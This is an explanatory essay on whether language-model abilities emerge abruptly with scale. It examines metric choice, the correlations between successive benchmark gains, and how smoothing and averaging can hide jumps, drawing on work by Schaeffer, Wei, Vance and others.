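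On multiple-choice tests, a small gain is hard to distinguish from luck. With four options and 100 questions, guessing scores 25% on average, with a standard error of 4.3 points. At the usual 95% confidence level, it would take roughly 7,000 questions to distinguish a true accuracy of 26% from guessing.

A larger test set can show that a score of zero was really 0.1%, which refutes the claim that the ability was absent. But a score that rises from 0.1% to 3% and then to 60% still looks like a jump on a linear vertical axis. The early gains are easy to see only on a logarithmic one.

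### GPT-3's arithmetic under two metrics

For their main experiment, Schaeffer and colleagues used the four GPT-3 models then available through OpenAI's public interface, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. They asked each model to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in the prompt, and scored each output in two ways.

Under exact match, performance rose sharply with model size when the answer had four or five digits. Token edit distance counts the additions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the model's answer into the correct one. By this measure, the same outputs improved smoothly with model size, and the number of errors grew roughly in proportion to the length of the answer. Since the outputs were identical, the difference between the two curves can only have come from the metric.

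Next they generated more test questions and scored them by exact match again. Every model, even the smallest, now did better than chance on both tasks. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as $p^L$ predicts. So the independence assumption is tolerable for these models on short sums, although it fails on the longer tasks that Raju and Netrapalli studied.

The weak point is that there are only four models. The largest is 26 times the size of the next, so a smooth-looking line through their scores can't rule out a sudden change inside that gap. Schaeffer and colleagues also didn't predict the largest model's score from the three smaller ones, which would have tested whether the smooth metric can be used to anticipate a larger model's performance.

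Edit distance is also an odd measure of how well a model adds. The correct answer to 100 + 278 is 378. Answers of 376 and 978 each have one wrong digit, so they get the same partial credit, although the first is off by 2 and the second by 600. This supports Wei's complaint that rules for partial credit are arbitrary, though even an arbitrary rule could be useful if it helped predict when models would start getting whole answers right.

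### Which BIG-bench metrics show jumps

Schaeffer and colleagues reason that if jumps came from the models, a model that jumps on a task should do so under any reasonable metric. They tested this on published BIG-bench results, using the breakthroughness measure to flag possible jumps, and found them under at most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics. Because that measure can be misleading, they also checked the tasks that Wei had labelled by hand as emergent. Those involved only 4 of the 39 metrics, and exact match and the multiple-choice grade together accounted for more than 92% of the cases.

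It is hard to say how far the 92% exceeds what one would expect, because Schaeffer and colleagues don't report what share of all BIG-bench tasks used exact match or multiple choice. These are among the most common ways to score a language model. If nearly all the tasks used them, nearly all jumps would appear under them whatever the cause.

Their follow-up is more convincing because it holds the task and the models fixed. They chose tasks on which Google's LaMDA family jumped under the multiple-choice grade. When they rescored the same models with the Brier score, the jumps disappeared. This also partly answers an objection that Wei and colleagues had already raised, that harsh scoring of long answers can't explain jumps on classification tasks. But the follow-up covers only one model family. PaLM, Gopher and Chinchilla, which supplied many of the best-known examples, were private, so outsiders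 could not rescore their outputs.

Schaeffer and colleagues add that chance may explain some jumps. BIG-bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families, and among so many combinations a few will show a sudden jump by chance. (They put the number of combinations at about a million, but these numbers multiply to 88,000.) Chance is a poor explanation for arithmetic, though, since both GPT-3 and LaMDA jumped on it.

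### Making jumps in vision models

Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no reports of abrupt jumps in image models, so they used these models to test whether a metric can create one. They trained families of small networks and scored them in ways that imitate the language benchmarks.

One family was autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then try to reconstruct it. Their average error on CIFAR100, a set of small photographs, fell smoothly as the networks grew. The researchers then replaced the average with the share of images whose error was below a fixed cut-off. For some cut-offs, this share stayed near zero and then rose sharply.

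Transformers that classified handwritten characters and convolutional networks that classified handwritten digits gave similar results. In both families, accuracy on single images improved gradually as the networks grew. When a network had to classify every image in a group correctly to get any credit, the curve was flat at first and then steep. For the digits, plotting fewer network sizes made the effect stronger.

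These experiments prove that a strict metric is enough to create a jump where a more lenient one shows steady progress. They can't prove that metrics caused the jumps in language models, because other causes can produce the same shape. But they give reason to doubt any claim, based only on a thresholded score, that a model changed suddenly.

### How far the argument reaches

Schaeffer and colleagues firmly establish that one set of model outputs can look sharp or smooth depending on the metric. In a figure caption in their May 2023 preprint, they wrote that the choice of metric creates emergent abilities, but they later changed the caption to say that it can explain them. In the conference version, they state that language models may still have emergent abilities and that only some of the claimed ones appear to be mirages.

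Public claims went further than the experiments support. In *AI’s Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), Schaeffer says of artificial general intelligence that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming". The experiments show only that, for some tasks, a smooth measure can be found after the larger models have been trained and scored. Predicting an ability requires choosing the measure in advance, extrapolating it correctly and converting the result into a success rate on whole answers.

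Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, made a similar objection in Quanta Magazine, saying that the paper doesn't explain how to predict which metrics will show an abrupt improvement, or when, so the abilities remain unpredictable in that sense. Windows on Theory adds that people may not know how to break a complex task into simpler, predictable parts until a model has solved it. Arithmetic is an unusually easy case because anyone can compare digits, but it is much less clear what would count as two-thirds of a mathematical proof.

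In his reply, Wei defends exact match and also gives evidence that changing the metric doesn't always smooth the curve. On a task that involves transliterating the International Phonetic Alphabet, the loss itself has a large kink that breaks the earlier trend. This contradicts the assumption of smoothly falling loss that the derivation depends on. He also plots BIG-bench metrics that award partial credit, and they still rise sharply at the same model size.

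Wei's evidence from partial-credit metrics is weaker than the evidence from the kink in the loss, because harsh scoring could explain jumps on some of those metrics but not the kink. BLEU, a common translation metric, compares runs of up to four words with a reference answer, and in its basic form gives zero if no four-word run matches. If each word is right independently with probability $p$, a particular run of four is right with probability $p^4$, which is 6% at $p = 0.5$ and 66% at $p = 0.9$. Schaeffer and colleagues' simulations confirm that BLEU changes sharply with small changes in the error rate.

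Wei also points to tasks on which scores fall over several model sizes and then rise sharply. If $p$ rises with size, so does $p^L$, so a metric that compounds steadily falling errors can't produce the decline. The models' behaviour on those tasks must have changed direction in some way, though a threshold might still exaggerate the speed of the recovery.

Alex Tamkin credited the paper with deftly separating the parts of multistep tasks, but told Quanta Magazine that "this is not the full story". He read the literature as showing that jumps remain even when the model has to predict only one step or the metric is continuous. He named no particular study there, but later work supports him. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) finds sharp rises in the probability of the correct token. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research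 on models' internal workings, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not others.

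## What a correlation coefficient shows and hides

Wei and Schaeffer disagree about the shape of a curve. In *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Alyssa Vance (2022) asked instead whether models that have recently improved a lot on a task will improve a lot again at the next size up. She concluded that recent gains have "exactly zero predictive power" for later ones. Her evidence is a set of correlation coefficients close to zero, so its strength depends on what else can produce near-zero coefficients.

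### Comparing one gain with the next

The method needs three models of increasing size. For each task, Vance calculated the gains in score from the first model to the second and from the second to the third. She plotted one gain against the other, with one point per task, and fitted a straight line. If models improve quickly on some tasks and slowly on others, the points should rise from left to right.

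She copied her scores from the papers on Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM. The Gopher paper, *Scaling Language Models* (2021), lists results on 62 multiple-choice BIG-bench tasks at six model sizes, from 44 million to 280 billion parameters, and on the 57 subjects of MMLU.

On both BIG-bench and MMLU, the gain from a small Gopher model to the 7.1-billion-parameter one did not predict the gain from there to 280 billion. For PaLM, the gain from 8 to 62 billion parameters explained almost none of the variation in the gain from 62 to 540 billion on BIG-bench (R² = 0.04), and a plot of 30 other language tasks looked similar. The only clear correlation was a negative one among the smaller Gopher models, between gains at around 1 billion parameters and gains at 7 billion.

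The published Gopher scores broadly support her claim. Across the 62 BIG-bench tasks, the gain from 417 million to 7.1 billion parameters correlates with the gain from 7.1 billion to 280 billion at r = 0.15. With 62 tasks, a correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.13, so 0.15 is hard to distinguish from zero.

Vance also found that gains within the Gopher family did not predict gains from Gopher to Chinchilla. The two models' BIG-bench scores in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the Chinchilla paper, give r = −0.01. But DeepMind trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, using a quarter of the parameters and nearly five times as much text, as *EfficientLLM* (2025) notes. The comparison therefore tests whether gains from scale predict gains from a better use of the same compute, which there is less reason to expect.

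Her result also concerns gains, not scores. A task's score at 7.1 billion parameters has a correlation of 0.64 with its score at 280 billion. Differences in chance accuracy inflate this correlation, because guessing yields 50% on some tasks and much less on others at every model size.

### Why Vance took zero seriously

Vance had expected progress on a task between one pair of models to correlate, positively or negatively, with progress between the next pair. If some tasks are easy and others hard, fast progress should predict more fast progress, giving a positive correlation. The correlation should be negative if all tasks are about equally hard and scores vary randomly, because an unusually good score would tend to be followed by a disappointing gain. She granted that the two effects could cancel out, but thought they were unlikely to do so exactly every time.

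She also tested the result by comparing different smaller models, using averages of smaller models, leaving out extreme values and checking by eye for patterns that a straight line would miss. None of these changed it. In a separate test on MMLU, one reader predicted the largest model's accuracy on each subject from the accuracies of three smaller models. Together, the three explained 8% of the variance, compared with 7% for the second-largest model alone.

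Vance compared task scores to a stock index that rises over the years although nobody can predict its next move. She also cited research on company profits which found that a company's recent growth doesn't predict its future growth. In this view, the average score improves reliably, but knowing which tasks improved last time doesn't help predict which will improve next.

### How noise can cancel a real trend

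Suppose three models are evenly spaced on a logarithmic axis, and the true score on each task rises by the same amount, $b$, at both steps. Tasks differ in $b$, with variance $t$. Each measured score also contains an independent error $e$, with variance $s$, from luck in the questions or the training run. The two gains are

$$g_1 = b + e_2 - e_1 \qquad\qquad g_2 = b + e_3 - e_2$$

Each gain has variance $t + 2s$. Both contain $b$, which adds $t$ to their covariance. Both also contain the middle model's error $e_2$, but with opposite signs, which subtracts $s$. The correlation is therefore

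$$r = \frac{t - s}{t + 2s}$$

A lucky score for the middle model makes the earlier gain look too large and the later gain too small. This lowers the correlation between the two gains, while real differences between tasks raise it.

| Ratio of real variance to noise ($t/s$) | Correlation |
|---|---|
| 0 (pure noise) | −0.50 |
| 0.4 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.75 |

In this example, each task improves at a constant rate. Someone who knew the true rates could forecast each task's real progress exactly, yet the correlation is zero when the two variances are equal.

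The effects don't have to cancel exactly to produce a correlation near zero. With 60 tasks, any correlation between about −0.26 and 0.26 lies within two standard errors of zero, and ratios from about 0.4 to 2 all produce a correlation in that range. Vance correctly argued from a 60-task simulation that a correlation of exactly zero is unusual, but her data show only correlations near zero, which are not unusual. Several of her plots also reuse the same Gopher or PaLM models, so they are not separate coincidences. As one reader pointed out, if pure noise gives a negative correlation, a result near zero means that the data contain enough signal to offset the noise.

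The PaLM result fits this reading well. Its R² of 0.04 could mean a correlation of 0.2 or −0.2, but another reader noted that the gains seemed to be positively correlated. By the formula, a correlation of 0.2 means that the real variance between tasks is 1.75 times the noise variance. A plot can therefore appear to show no relationship even when there are large and lasting differences in how fast tasks improve.

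A simple way to stop the middle score from counting twice is to compare gains that share no model. With four evenly spaced models, the gain from the first to the second and the gain from the third to the fourth correlate at

$$r = \frac{t}{t + 2s}$$

which is 0.33 when the variances are equal. The Gopher scores allow a rough version of this test, and it doesn't rescue the forecaster. The gain from 417 million to 1.4 billion parameters correlates with the gain from 7.1 to 280 billion at only 0.11. Noise in a shared score therefore can't be the main reason for the weak correlation on Gopher's BIG-bench results. The early gains themselves seem to carry little information.

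A task's earlier gains may carry some information about its later ones. Thirteen of the 62 tasks gained more than 10 points between 417 million and 7.1 billion parameters. Those 13 gained an average of 19 points at the last step in model size, compared with 11 for the other tasks. The difference is about 1.6 standard errors, and the 10-point cut-off is arbitrary, so this is weak evidence.

### Zero correlation without any noise

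Now suppose there is no noise, and each task jumps at most once, always by the same amount $J$. A share $q$ of tasks jumps between the first and second models, another share $q$ jumps between the second and third, and no task jumps in both intervals. The product of the two gains is then zero for every task, so the covariance is $-q^2J^2$. Each gain has variance $q(1-q)J^2$, and

$$r = -\frac{q}{1-q}$$

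If 10% of tasks jump in each interval, the correlation is −0.11. At 20% it is −0.25, which for 62 tasks is still just within two standard errors of zero. Each task follows a fixed rule with no randomness, but the coefficient looks the same as one from noisy data.

One of Vance's readers used a similar idea to explain her result. The reader suggested that a model is in one of three states on any task: floundering, learning fast or at its plateau. If models pass through the middle state quickly, they will rarely be learning fast during two steps in a row, so one gain will be a poor predictor of the next. The reader took the lack of correlation as evidence that once a model can do a task at all, it needs only slightly more scale to reach its plateau.

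Correlation is calculated across the whole set of tasks, and the formula gives a negative value for a mixture of early and late jumps, so the argument's assumption that each such task contributes zero correlation is wrong. A bigger problem is that steady progress plus noise also gives a correlation near zero, so Vance's result can't be used as evidence for sudden jumps.

Smooth curves can produce any of these results too. For example, suppose five tasks follow the logistic curve described earlier, with steepness $a = 1$ and difficulties of −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4. The middle model always has capability 0, and only the amount of capability added by each step in size changes.

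| Task difficulty | Two gains, in points (1 unit per step) | Two gains (2.5 units per step) | Two gains (8 units per step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 3, 1 | 16, 2 | 96, 2 |
| −2 | 15, 7 | 50, 11 | 88, 12 |
| 0 | 23, 23 | 42, 42 | 50, 50 |
| 2 | 7, 15 | 11, 50 | 12, 88 |
| 4 | 1, 3 | 2, 16 | 2, 96 |
| **Correlation** | **0.81** | **−0.01** | **−1.00** |

When the steps between model sizes are small, each task's score rises over several sizes. Tasks near the middle of their rise gain a lot at both steps and tasks near either end gain little at both, so the correlation between the two gains is strongly positive. When the steps are large, most tasks make nearly all their gains in one step and little in the other, so the correlation is negative. In between, it is almost exactly zero, although the same simple formula produces every score. A developer who trained more sizes of the same model would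 therefore get a different correlation, even though the models and tasks had not changed.

Vance had an answer to this. Several readers suggested that she replace percentages with logits. The logit of a score $p$ is

$$\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

and it turns a logistic curve into a straight line. If tasks differ in steepness and there is no noise, the two logit gains should correlate perfectly when the steps are equal. She converted the Gopher scores and still found zero. This is good evidence against the idea that her result comes only from simple logistic curves running between 0% and 100%.

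Converting scores to logits works less well for multiple-choice tests, because the curve starts at the guessing rate. Suppose a model knows the answer to 2%, then 12%, then 50% of the questions on a four-option test and guesses the rest. The logit of the share it knows rises by about 2 each time. But its scores are about 26%, 34% and 62.5%, and their logits rise by 0.36 and then 1.18. To allow for guessing on MMLU, Vance subtracted 14 points, the lowest score in her data, before converting. A model that only guesses scores about 25%, so this leaves it at 11% instead of zero. Subtracting the full 25 points would make some scores negative, and negative numbers have no logit.

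So a forecaster cannot tell from the correlation whether tasks improve steadily but are measured noisily, jump at different model sizes, or follow smooth curves that the developer sampled at too few sizes. More questions per task could improve forecasts in the first case, and more model sizes could help in the last. Vance's practical finding, that nobody could predict much about the next gain from two earlier scores per task, holds up better than her title.

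### Floors, small tests and a single model family

A common objection is that the small models were too weak for their gains to mean anything. This objection is hard to answer on MMLU. Between the smallest Gopher model with MMLU results and the 7.1-billion-parameter one, the average score rose from 25.7% to 29.5%, so both stayed near the guessing rate. A typical subject has around 100 questions, so a score at that level has a standard error of about 4.3 points. The gain between two such scores has a standard error of about 6.1 points, which is larger than the average gain of 3.8 points.

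Vance replied that noise of this kind should make the correlation negative, and not zero. The derivation above supports her if both gains are pure noise. On MMLU only the earlier ones were. The later gains ranged from −3 to 56 points, with a standard deviation of about 16, because the largest model had learned some subjects and not others. If the earlier gains are nothing but noise and the later ones have total variance $V$, then

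$$r = -\frac{s}{\sqrt{2s \cdot V}} = -\sqrt{\frac{s}{2V}}$$

With $s = 4.3^2$ and $V = 16^2$, the expected correlation is about −0.19, which is within two standard errors of zero for 57 subjects. The MMLU plot therefore looks as it would if the small models had been guessing throughout, so it is not evidence about whether real early gains predict later ones.

The small models showed more progress on BIG-bench, but *Scaling Language Models* still describes a step change between 7.1 and 280 billion parameters on 41 of 51 task categories. Vance pointed out that the scores of the roughly 400-million and 7-billion models differed far more than chance would explain (p = 6 × 10<sup>−7</sup>). This shows that the larger model was better on average, but an average gain over dozens of tasks can be clearly above zero even when the gain on any one of them is mostly luck.

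Luck on a single task can noticeably change the correlation. On GRE Reading Comprehension, Gopher's score rose from 27% to 50% at 7.1 billion parameters and fell back to 27% at 280 billion. All six of its scores on the task are multiples of 1/22, which suggests that the test had 22 questions. If so, the rise and the fall were each a difference of only five correct answers. Leaving out this task raises the correlation between gains from 0.15 to 0.26, which is close to the limit of what chance would explain.

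Readers proposed using larger groups of questions, although Vance wanted to predict single tasks. One reader noted that MMLU subjects have from about 100 to 1,534 questions each, and that the benchmark's designers group the subjects into four broad areas and advise against drawing conclusions from single ones. Averages are also easier to forecast. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* fitted S-shaped curves to overall scores on MMLU and a hard subset of BIG-bench, and predicted results at ten times the compute with an average error of 6 percentage points.

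Gwern, a pseudonymous writer, also objected that all the points in each of Vance's plots come from the same few models. If the 7.1-billion-parameter Gopher happened to train badly, that would affect many tasks at once. Splitting the benchmark into more tasks would add points without adding models, so in Gwern's view the sample size was 1, not 62. Vance replied that the division into tasks isn't arbitrary, since questions within a task resemble each other much more than questions from different tasks. That justifies treating tasks as units, but it doesn't address the shortage of models. The standard error of 0.13 covers variation between tasks. To learn how much the correlation would vary between training runs, someone would have to retrain the model family from other random seeds.

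Gwern also objected to comparing models that differ in size by only about a factor of ten, a problem statisticians call restricted range. Suppose a score rises by 10 points for every tenfold increase in size, and each measurement has an error with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the models are spread evenly over a 10,000-fold range of sizes, size and score correlate at 0.92. Over a tenfold range, the correlation is only 0.50, even though the relationship and the noise are the same, because the trend accounts for less of the variation in scores. Vance's plots have the same problem because their horizontal axis is the earlier gain. When most tasks have earlier gains close to zero, the range is too narrow to reveal a link with later gains, even if one exists.

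### Which gains count as equal

Before correlating gains, a researcher has to choose how to measure them. In percentage points, a rise in accuracy from 5% to 15% equals a rise from 85% to 95%. One reader argued that research on scaling laws makes it more natural to measure the fall in the logarithm of the error rate. By that measure, the second gain is much larger, because it cuts errors from 15% to 5%, while the first cuts them from 95% to 85%.

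| Rise in score | Gain in points | Fall in log-error | Gain in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to 15% | 10 | 0.11 | 1.21 |
| 50% to 60% | 10 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| 85% to 95% | 10 | 1.10 | 1.21 |

The reader found that Gopher's gains were more strongly correlated when measured in log-error, especially among the smaller models. Vance suspected that this had little to do with the logarithm and was instead regression to the mean, the tendency of a lucky score to be followed by a more ordinary one. The reader then posted a graph in ordinary percentage points that also showed a large correlation, which supports her suspicion. Another reader asked how much of the pattern depended on a single outlier.

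Log-error has a better theoretical basis than percentages for models that already make few errors, because loss falls by a fixed fraction each time compute grows by a given factor. But for the small Gopher models, almost every gain looks tiny in log-error. A score based on a few dozen questions also depends partly on luck, whether it is expressed as a percentage, log-error or logit.

### High correlations that hide a jump

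Correlation can also fail in the opposite direction, by staying high when scores jump. If ten models are evenly spaced in size, and the five smallest score 0 while the five largest score 1, the correlation between size and score is 0.87, and a straight line explains 76% of the variance. But the line predicts 0.42 for the fifth model and 0.58 for the sixth, a rise of about 0.15 where the actual scores rise by 1.

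Testing more models wouldn't help. For $n$ evenly spaced models with the jump in the middle,

$$r = \frac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\cdot\frac{n}{\sqrt{n^2-1}}$$

which approaches 0.866 as $n$ grows. A thousand models would still give 0.87. The correlation is high because scores are low on the left and high on the right, and it barely registers how they got from one level to the other. A high R² is weak evidence of a steady trend for the same reason, and in 2026 one concealed a break in data on frontier models.

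In 1973, the statistician Francis Anscombe showed that datasets with very different shapes can have the same correlation coefficient. As Scientific American recounts, he wanted to counter the belief that "numerical calculations are exact, but graphs are rough". He constructed four sets of eleven points with the same averages, nearly the same variances, the same best-fitting line and the same correlation of 0.82. The first is an ordinary scatter around a rising line. The second is a smooth arc that rises, levels off and starts to fall. In the third, ten points lie almost exactly on a line and one sits far above it. In the fourth, ten points have the same x-value, and one distant point determines the slope of the best-fitting line.

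The last two datasets in Anscombe's quartet resemble patterns in scaling data. In the third, one point lies above an otherwise perfect line, as happens when performance jumps at the second-largest model size and the largest model returns to the old trend. The fourth has a cluster of points and one point far to the right, which is roughly how the Gopher models look when size is plotted on a linear axis. In that case, the largest model's score largely determines the fitted slope.

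In *Same Stats, Different Graphs* (2017), Justin Matejka and George Fitzmaurice started from the Datasaurus, a drawing of a dinosaur made of 142 points, and nudged the points at random. They kept only nudges that moved the points towards a target shape and left the averages, standard deviations and correlation unchanged to two decimal places. The results include a star, a bullseye and sets of parallel lines, all with a correlation of about −0.06. A forecaster who saw only that number might conclude that the two quantities were unrelated.

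Vance plotted her data, as Anscombe recommended, but a plot of one gain against another doesn't show each task's actual scores. A task that scored 20, 30 and 40 appears at the same point as one that scored 70, 80 and 90, because both gained 10 points each time. One reader suggested plotting each task's scores across a whole series of models, which would show whether they were flat, climbing or levelling off.

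### What rank correlation mends

Rank correlation replaces each value with its rank, from lowest to highest, and then calculates the ordinary coefficient from the ranks. It measures whether larger models tend to score higher, but not by how much. The most common version is Spearman's. Calculated from Anscombe's data, Spearman's coefficient varies much more across his four sets than the ordinary coefficient does.

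| Anscombe's data set | Ordinary correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Scatter around a line | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Smooth arc | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Line with one point far above it | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| Ten points at one position, one far away | 0.82 | 0.50 |

A rank correlation limits the influence of extreme values. In the Gopher data, the rank correlation between earlier and later gains is 0.15, the same as the ordinary correlation. Leaving out GRE Reading Comprehension raises the rank correlation only to 0.20, compared with 0.26 for the ordinary one. A rank correlation is also the same on logarithmic and linear axes, since taking the logarithm of model size doesn't change the order of the models.

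Rank correlations still depend on whether scores are expressed as percentages, log-error or logits, because these scales keep the scores in the same order but can reorder the gains. A rise from 50% to 62% is larger than a rise from 5% to 15% in percentage points but smaller in logits. Using ranks also doesn't remove the effect of noise in the middle score, which both gains share. If both gains are only normally distributed noise, the expected rank correlation is −0.48, almost the same as the ordinary correlation of −0.50.

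Rank correlation can't show a jump in scores that keep rising with model size, because it equals 1 however much of the rise comes at one step. Five models of evenly spaced sizes that score 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 have a rank correlation of 1 with size, and so do five that score 10, 11, 12, 13 and 50. The ordinary correlation coefficient at least falls to 0.75 in the second case.

*Scaling Language Models* reports rank correlations between model size and BIG-bench accuracy of 0.33 for single tasks and 0.58 for categories of tasks. Subtracting each question's guessing rate first raises them to 0.38 and 0.62, because some of the apparent disagreement between tasks came only from how many answer choices they offered. Grouping tasks into categories raises the correlations much more because it averages out chance variation on single tasks, but it can also hide jumps on those tasks.

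## What smoothing and averaging do to a jump

Besides grouping tasks, researchers steady noisy scores by averaging neighbouring points on a curve, runs that differ only in seed, and copies of a model saved late in training. These methods all reduce random error, but they also blur a jump whenever the average mixes scores from before and after it.

### Moving averages and local regression

A moving average replaces each score with the mean of the scores around it. With a window of five points,

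$$\tilde{y}_i = \frac{y_{i-2}+y_{i-1}+y_i+y_{i+1}+y_{i+2}}{5}$$

Suppose the score jumps from 0 to 1 between two neighbouring models. As the five-model window moves across the jump, it includes one more high score each time, so the smoothed curve climbs from 0 to 1 in five rises of 0.2. If each model is twice the size of the last, the jump now appears spread over a 32-fold increase in size.

Smoothing can even make a jump look like proof of a steady trend. If the first five of ten models score 0 and the last five score 1, the correlation between score and model order is 0.87. A five-point moving average replaces those scores with six values (0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1) that lie exactly on a straight line. The correlation then rises to 1.

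In return, the window reduces noise. If the scores have independent random errors, the mean of $w$ scores has an error $\sqrt{w}$ times smaller, so a five-point window reduces the error to 45% of that of a single score. Smoothing leaves a straight-line trend unchanged. But the remaining noise is harder to recognise, because neighbouring averages share four of their five scores. Their errors therefore have a correlation of 0.8, and the smoothed curve drifts in slow waves that can be mistaken for real progress.

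A wider window reduces noise further but spreads the jump over more data points. The rise between neighbouring scores and its standard error shrink by the same factor, so comparing neighbours doesn't make the jump any easier to detect. Take a jump of 10 points in scores that each have a standard error of 5. The difference between two neighbouring scores has a standard error of 7.1, so the jump is 1.4 standard errors. After smoothing with a five-score window, the largest rise between neighbours is 2 points with a standard error of 1.4, so the ratio is still 1.4.

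A much better method is to compare the average of the five scores before the suspected jump with the average of the five after it. The difference is 10 points, with a standard error of 3.2. This assumes that scores are level on each side and that the analyst didn't pick the location because the gap looked large there. If scores were already rising, the analyst has to fit a line to each side.

*Improving Accuracy and Temporal Resolution of Learning Curve Estimation* gives an example from a learning experiment with 20 subjects and breaks between sessions. A moving window that spanned the breaks produced a smooth S-shaped curve and hid their effects.

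Local regression, or LOESS, is a more refined smoother that fits a straight line or a parabola to the data nearest each point, with the most weight on the closest data. The height of the fitted curve at that point is the smoothed value. In the middle of an evenly spaced series, the straight-line version is a moving average with unequal weights, so it has the same problem. The table compares LOESS with a five-point moving average and a running median, which takes the middle value of each window instead of the mean.

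| Position | Raw score | Moving average (5 points) | LOESS (straight line, 7 points) | Running median (5 points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third before the jump | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second before | 0 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Last before | 0 | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0 |
| First after | 1 | 0.6 | 0.64 | 1 |
| Second after | 1 | 0.8 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Third after | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Random error left** | **100%** | **45%** | **48%** | **54%** |

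LOESS turns the step into an S-shape, the shape researchers expect from gradual logistic progress. When it fits parabolas instead of lines, the four middle values become −0.08, 0.23, 0.77 and 1.08, so the curve also dips before the jump and overshoots after it. The running median keeps the step in place and removes a single outlier, but leaves slightly more noise.

The choice of window also depends on how many points there are. A centred five-point window has no value for the two largest models, which usually matter most to a forecaster. Averaging each score with the four before it covers those models, but the smoothed curve doesn't pass the midpoint of a jump until the third model after it. The centred window would give only two averages for the six Gopher models and none for the three PaLM models. Moving averages are therefore better suited to dense data, such as scores that developers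 record throughout a training run.

### Averages over tasks

A benchmark average can hide jumps even if nobody has smoothed the curve. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, each of which steps from 0 to 100% at its own model size, and these sizes are evenly spaced on a log scale across four factors of ten. One task then jumps each time model size grows by about 10%, but each jump raises the average by only one point, so the average rises gradually, by 25 points per factor of ten.

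If each of a hundred tasks jumps from 0 to 100% at its own threshold size, the average score at any size equals the share of tasks that have already jumped. The average rises in a straight line if the thresholds are evenly spread, follows an S-curve if they bunch around the middle, and jumps if they coincide. It therefore shows where the thresholds lie but not how sharp the individual curves are. A hundred tasks that each improved steadily across the whole range would produce the same straight line as evenly spread jumps. Telling the two cases apart requires the scores for individual tasks. Halfway along the range, half of the jumping tasks would score 0 and half 100%, while all the steady ones would score 50%.

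*EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark from ByteDance's Seed research team, shows the effect with current AI agents. Five models worked for 12 hours on each of 134 long tasks, such as software projects and mathematical proofs. Performance on some tasks rose smoothly, while on others it had long plateaus and abrupt jumps. Yet the average over all tasks followed an S-curve in the logarithm of working time, with an R² of 0.998. The fit improved as the team averaged over more tasks.

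A curve fitted to the first 6.5 hours predicted the average for the remaining hours with a typical error below one point, but it did not predict which task would have the next breakthrough. The horizontal axis is working time rather than model size, and the curve is fitted to the best score so far, which can't fall.

Psychologists have warned about averaged learning curves since the 1930s, according to *Slow or sudden*, a review of research on animal learning. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* describes how learners who each discover a rule suddenly, but at different times, produce a gradual group curve. *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves* (Donner and Hardy, 2015) examined 25,280 individual curves from four cognitive tasks. Averaged curves suggest a single smooth power law, but several power-law pieces joined together fit the individual curves significantly better, even after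 allowing for the extra complexity.

### The quantization model

Could the smooth fall in a language model's loss also be an average over many jumps? Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that it is. They assume that models learn separate pieces of knowledge or skill, which they call quanta, and that a model either has a quantum or lacks it. Models learn the most useful quanta first, and the frequency with which text calls for the $k$-th quantum follows a power law:

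$$p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

A model that has learned the first $n$ quanta still makes the larger error wherever text calls for a rarer one. Adding up those errors gives an average loss of approximately

$$L_n \approx a + c\,n^{-\alpha}$$

where $a$ is the loss that would remain after learning every quantum and $c$ is a constant. If each quantum takes up the same number of parameters, $n$ is proportional to model size, and the part of the loss that training can remove falls as a power law in size.

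The separate jumps are too small to see in the average loss. With $\alpha = 0.083$, the value Michaud and colleagues measured for a family of language models, about one prediction in 22,000 depends on the thousandth quantum. If learning that quantum cut the loss on those predictions from 5 to 1, the average loss would fall by only 0.0002.

The researchers first tested the idea on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks, some of which appear much more often than others. In each subtask, the network must determine whether the number of 1s at three particular positions in a 100-bit string is odd or even. The researchers trained simple networks with a hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons. Average loss fell as a power law, but on individual subtasks the networks failed below a certain scale and succeeded above it. This shows that the mechanism can work, though the researchers had designed the data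 to consist of separate skills.

The evidence from real language models is weaker. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss on about 10 million tokens for Pythia, a family of public models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters (not counting those that store the vocabulary). Loss on some tokens dropped abruptly at one model size, but on most it fell at several sizes. This fits the theory if most tokens depend on many quanta. But the theory is then hard to refute with loss curves, because it allows both sharp and gradual ones.

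The researchers acknowledge that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation. They also had only one run per model size, so some of the abrupt drops could be noise. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) adds that the model predicts well how loss falls as parameters increase, but usually underestimates how fast it falls with more training steps.

If the quantization model is right, a benchmark score jumps when the task depends on one quantum, or on several that models learn at about the same scale. The score rises steadily when the task depends on quanta that are far apart in the learning order. Michaud and colleagues suggest that researchers might be able to forecast when models will learn a skill if they could estimate how often it helps predict the training text.

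### Breakthroughs inside a smooth loss curve

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for jumps within single training runs. They split the loss by example and also by direction of change in the model's parameters, because one example may depend on several skills that the model learns at different times. Their method, POLCA, first finds directions in which the loss curves most strongly. It then estimates how much movement in each direction contributed to the change in loss on each example:

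$$\Delta L(x) \approx \sum_b \langle b, \nabla L(x)\rangle\,\langle b, \Delta\theta\rangle$$

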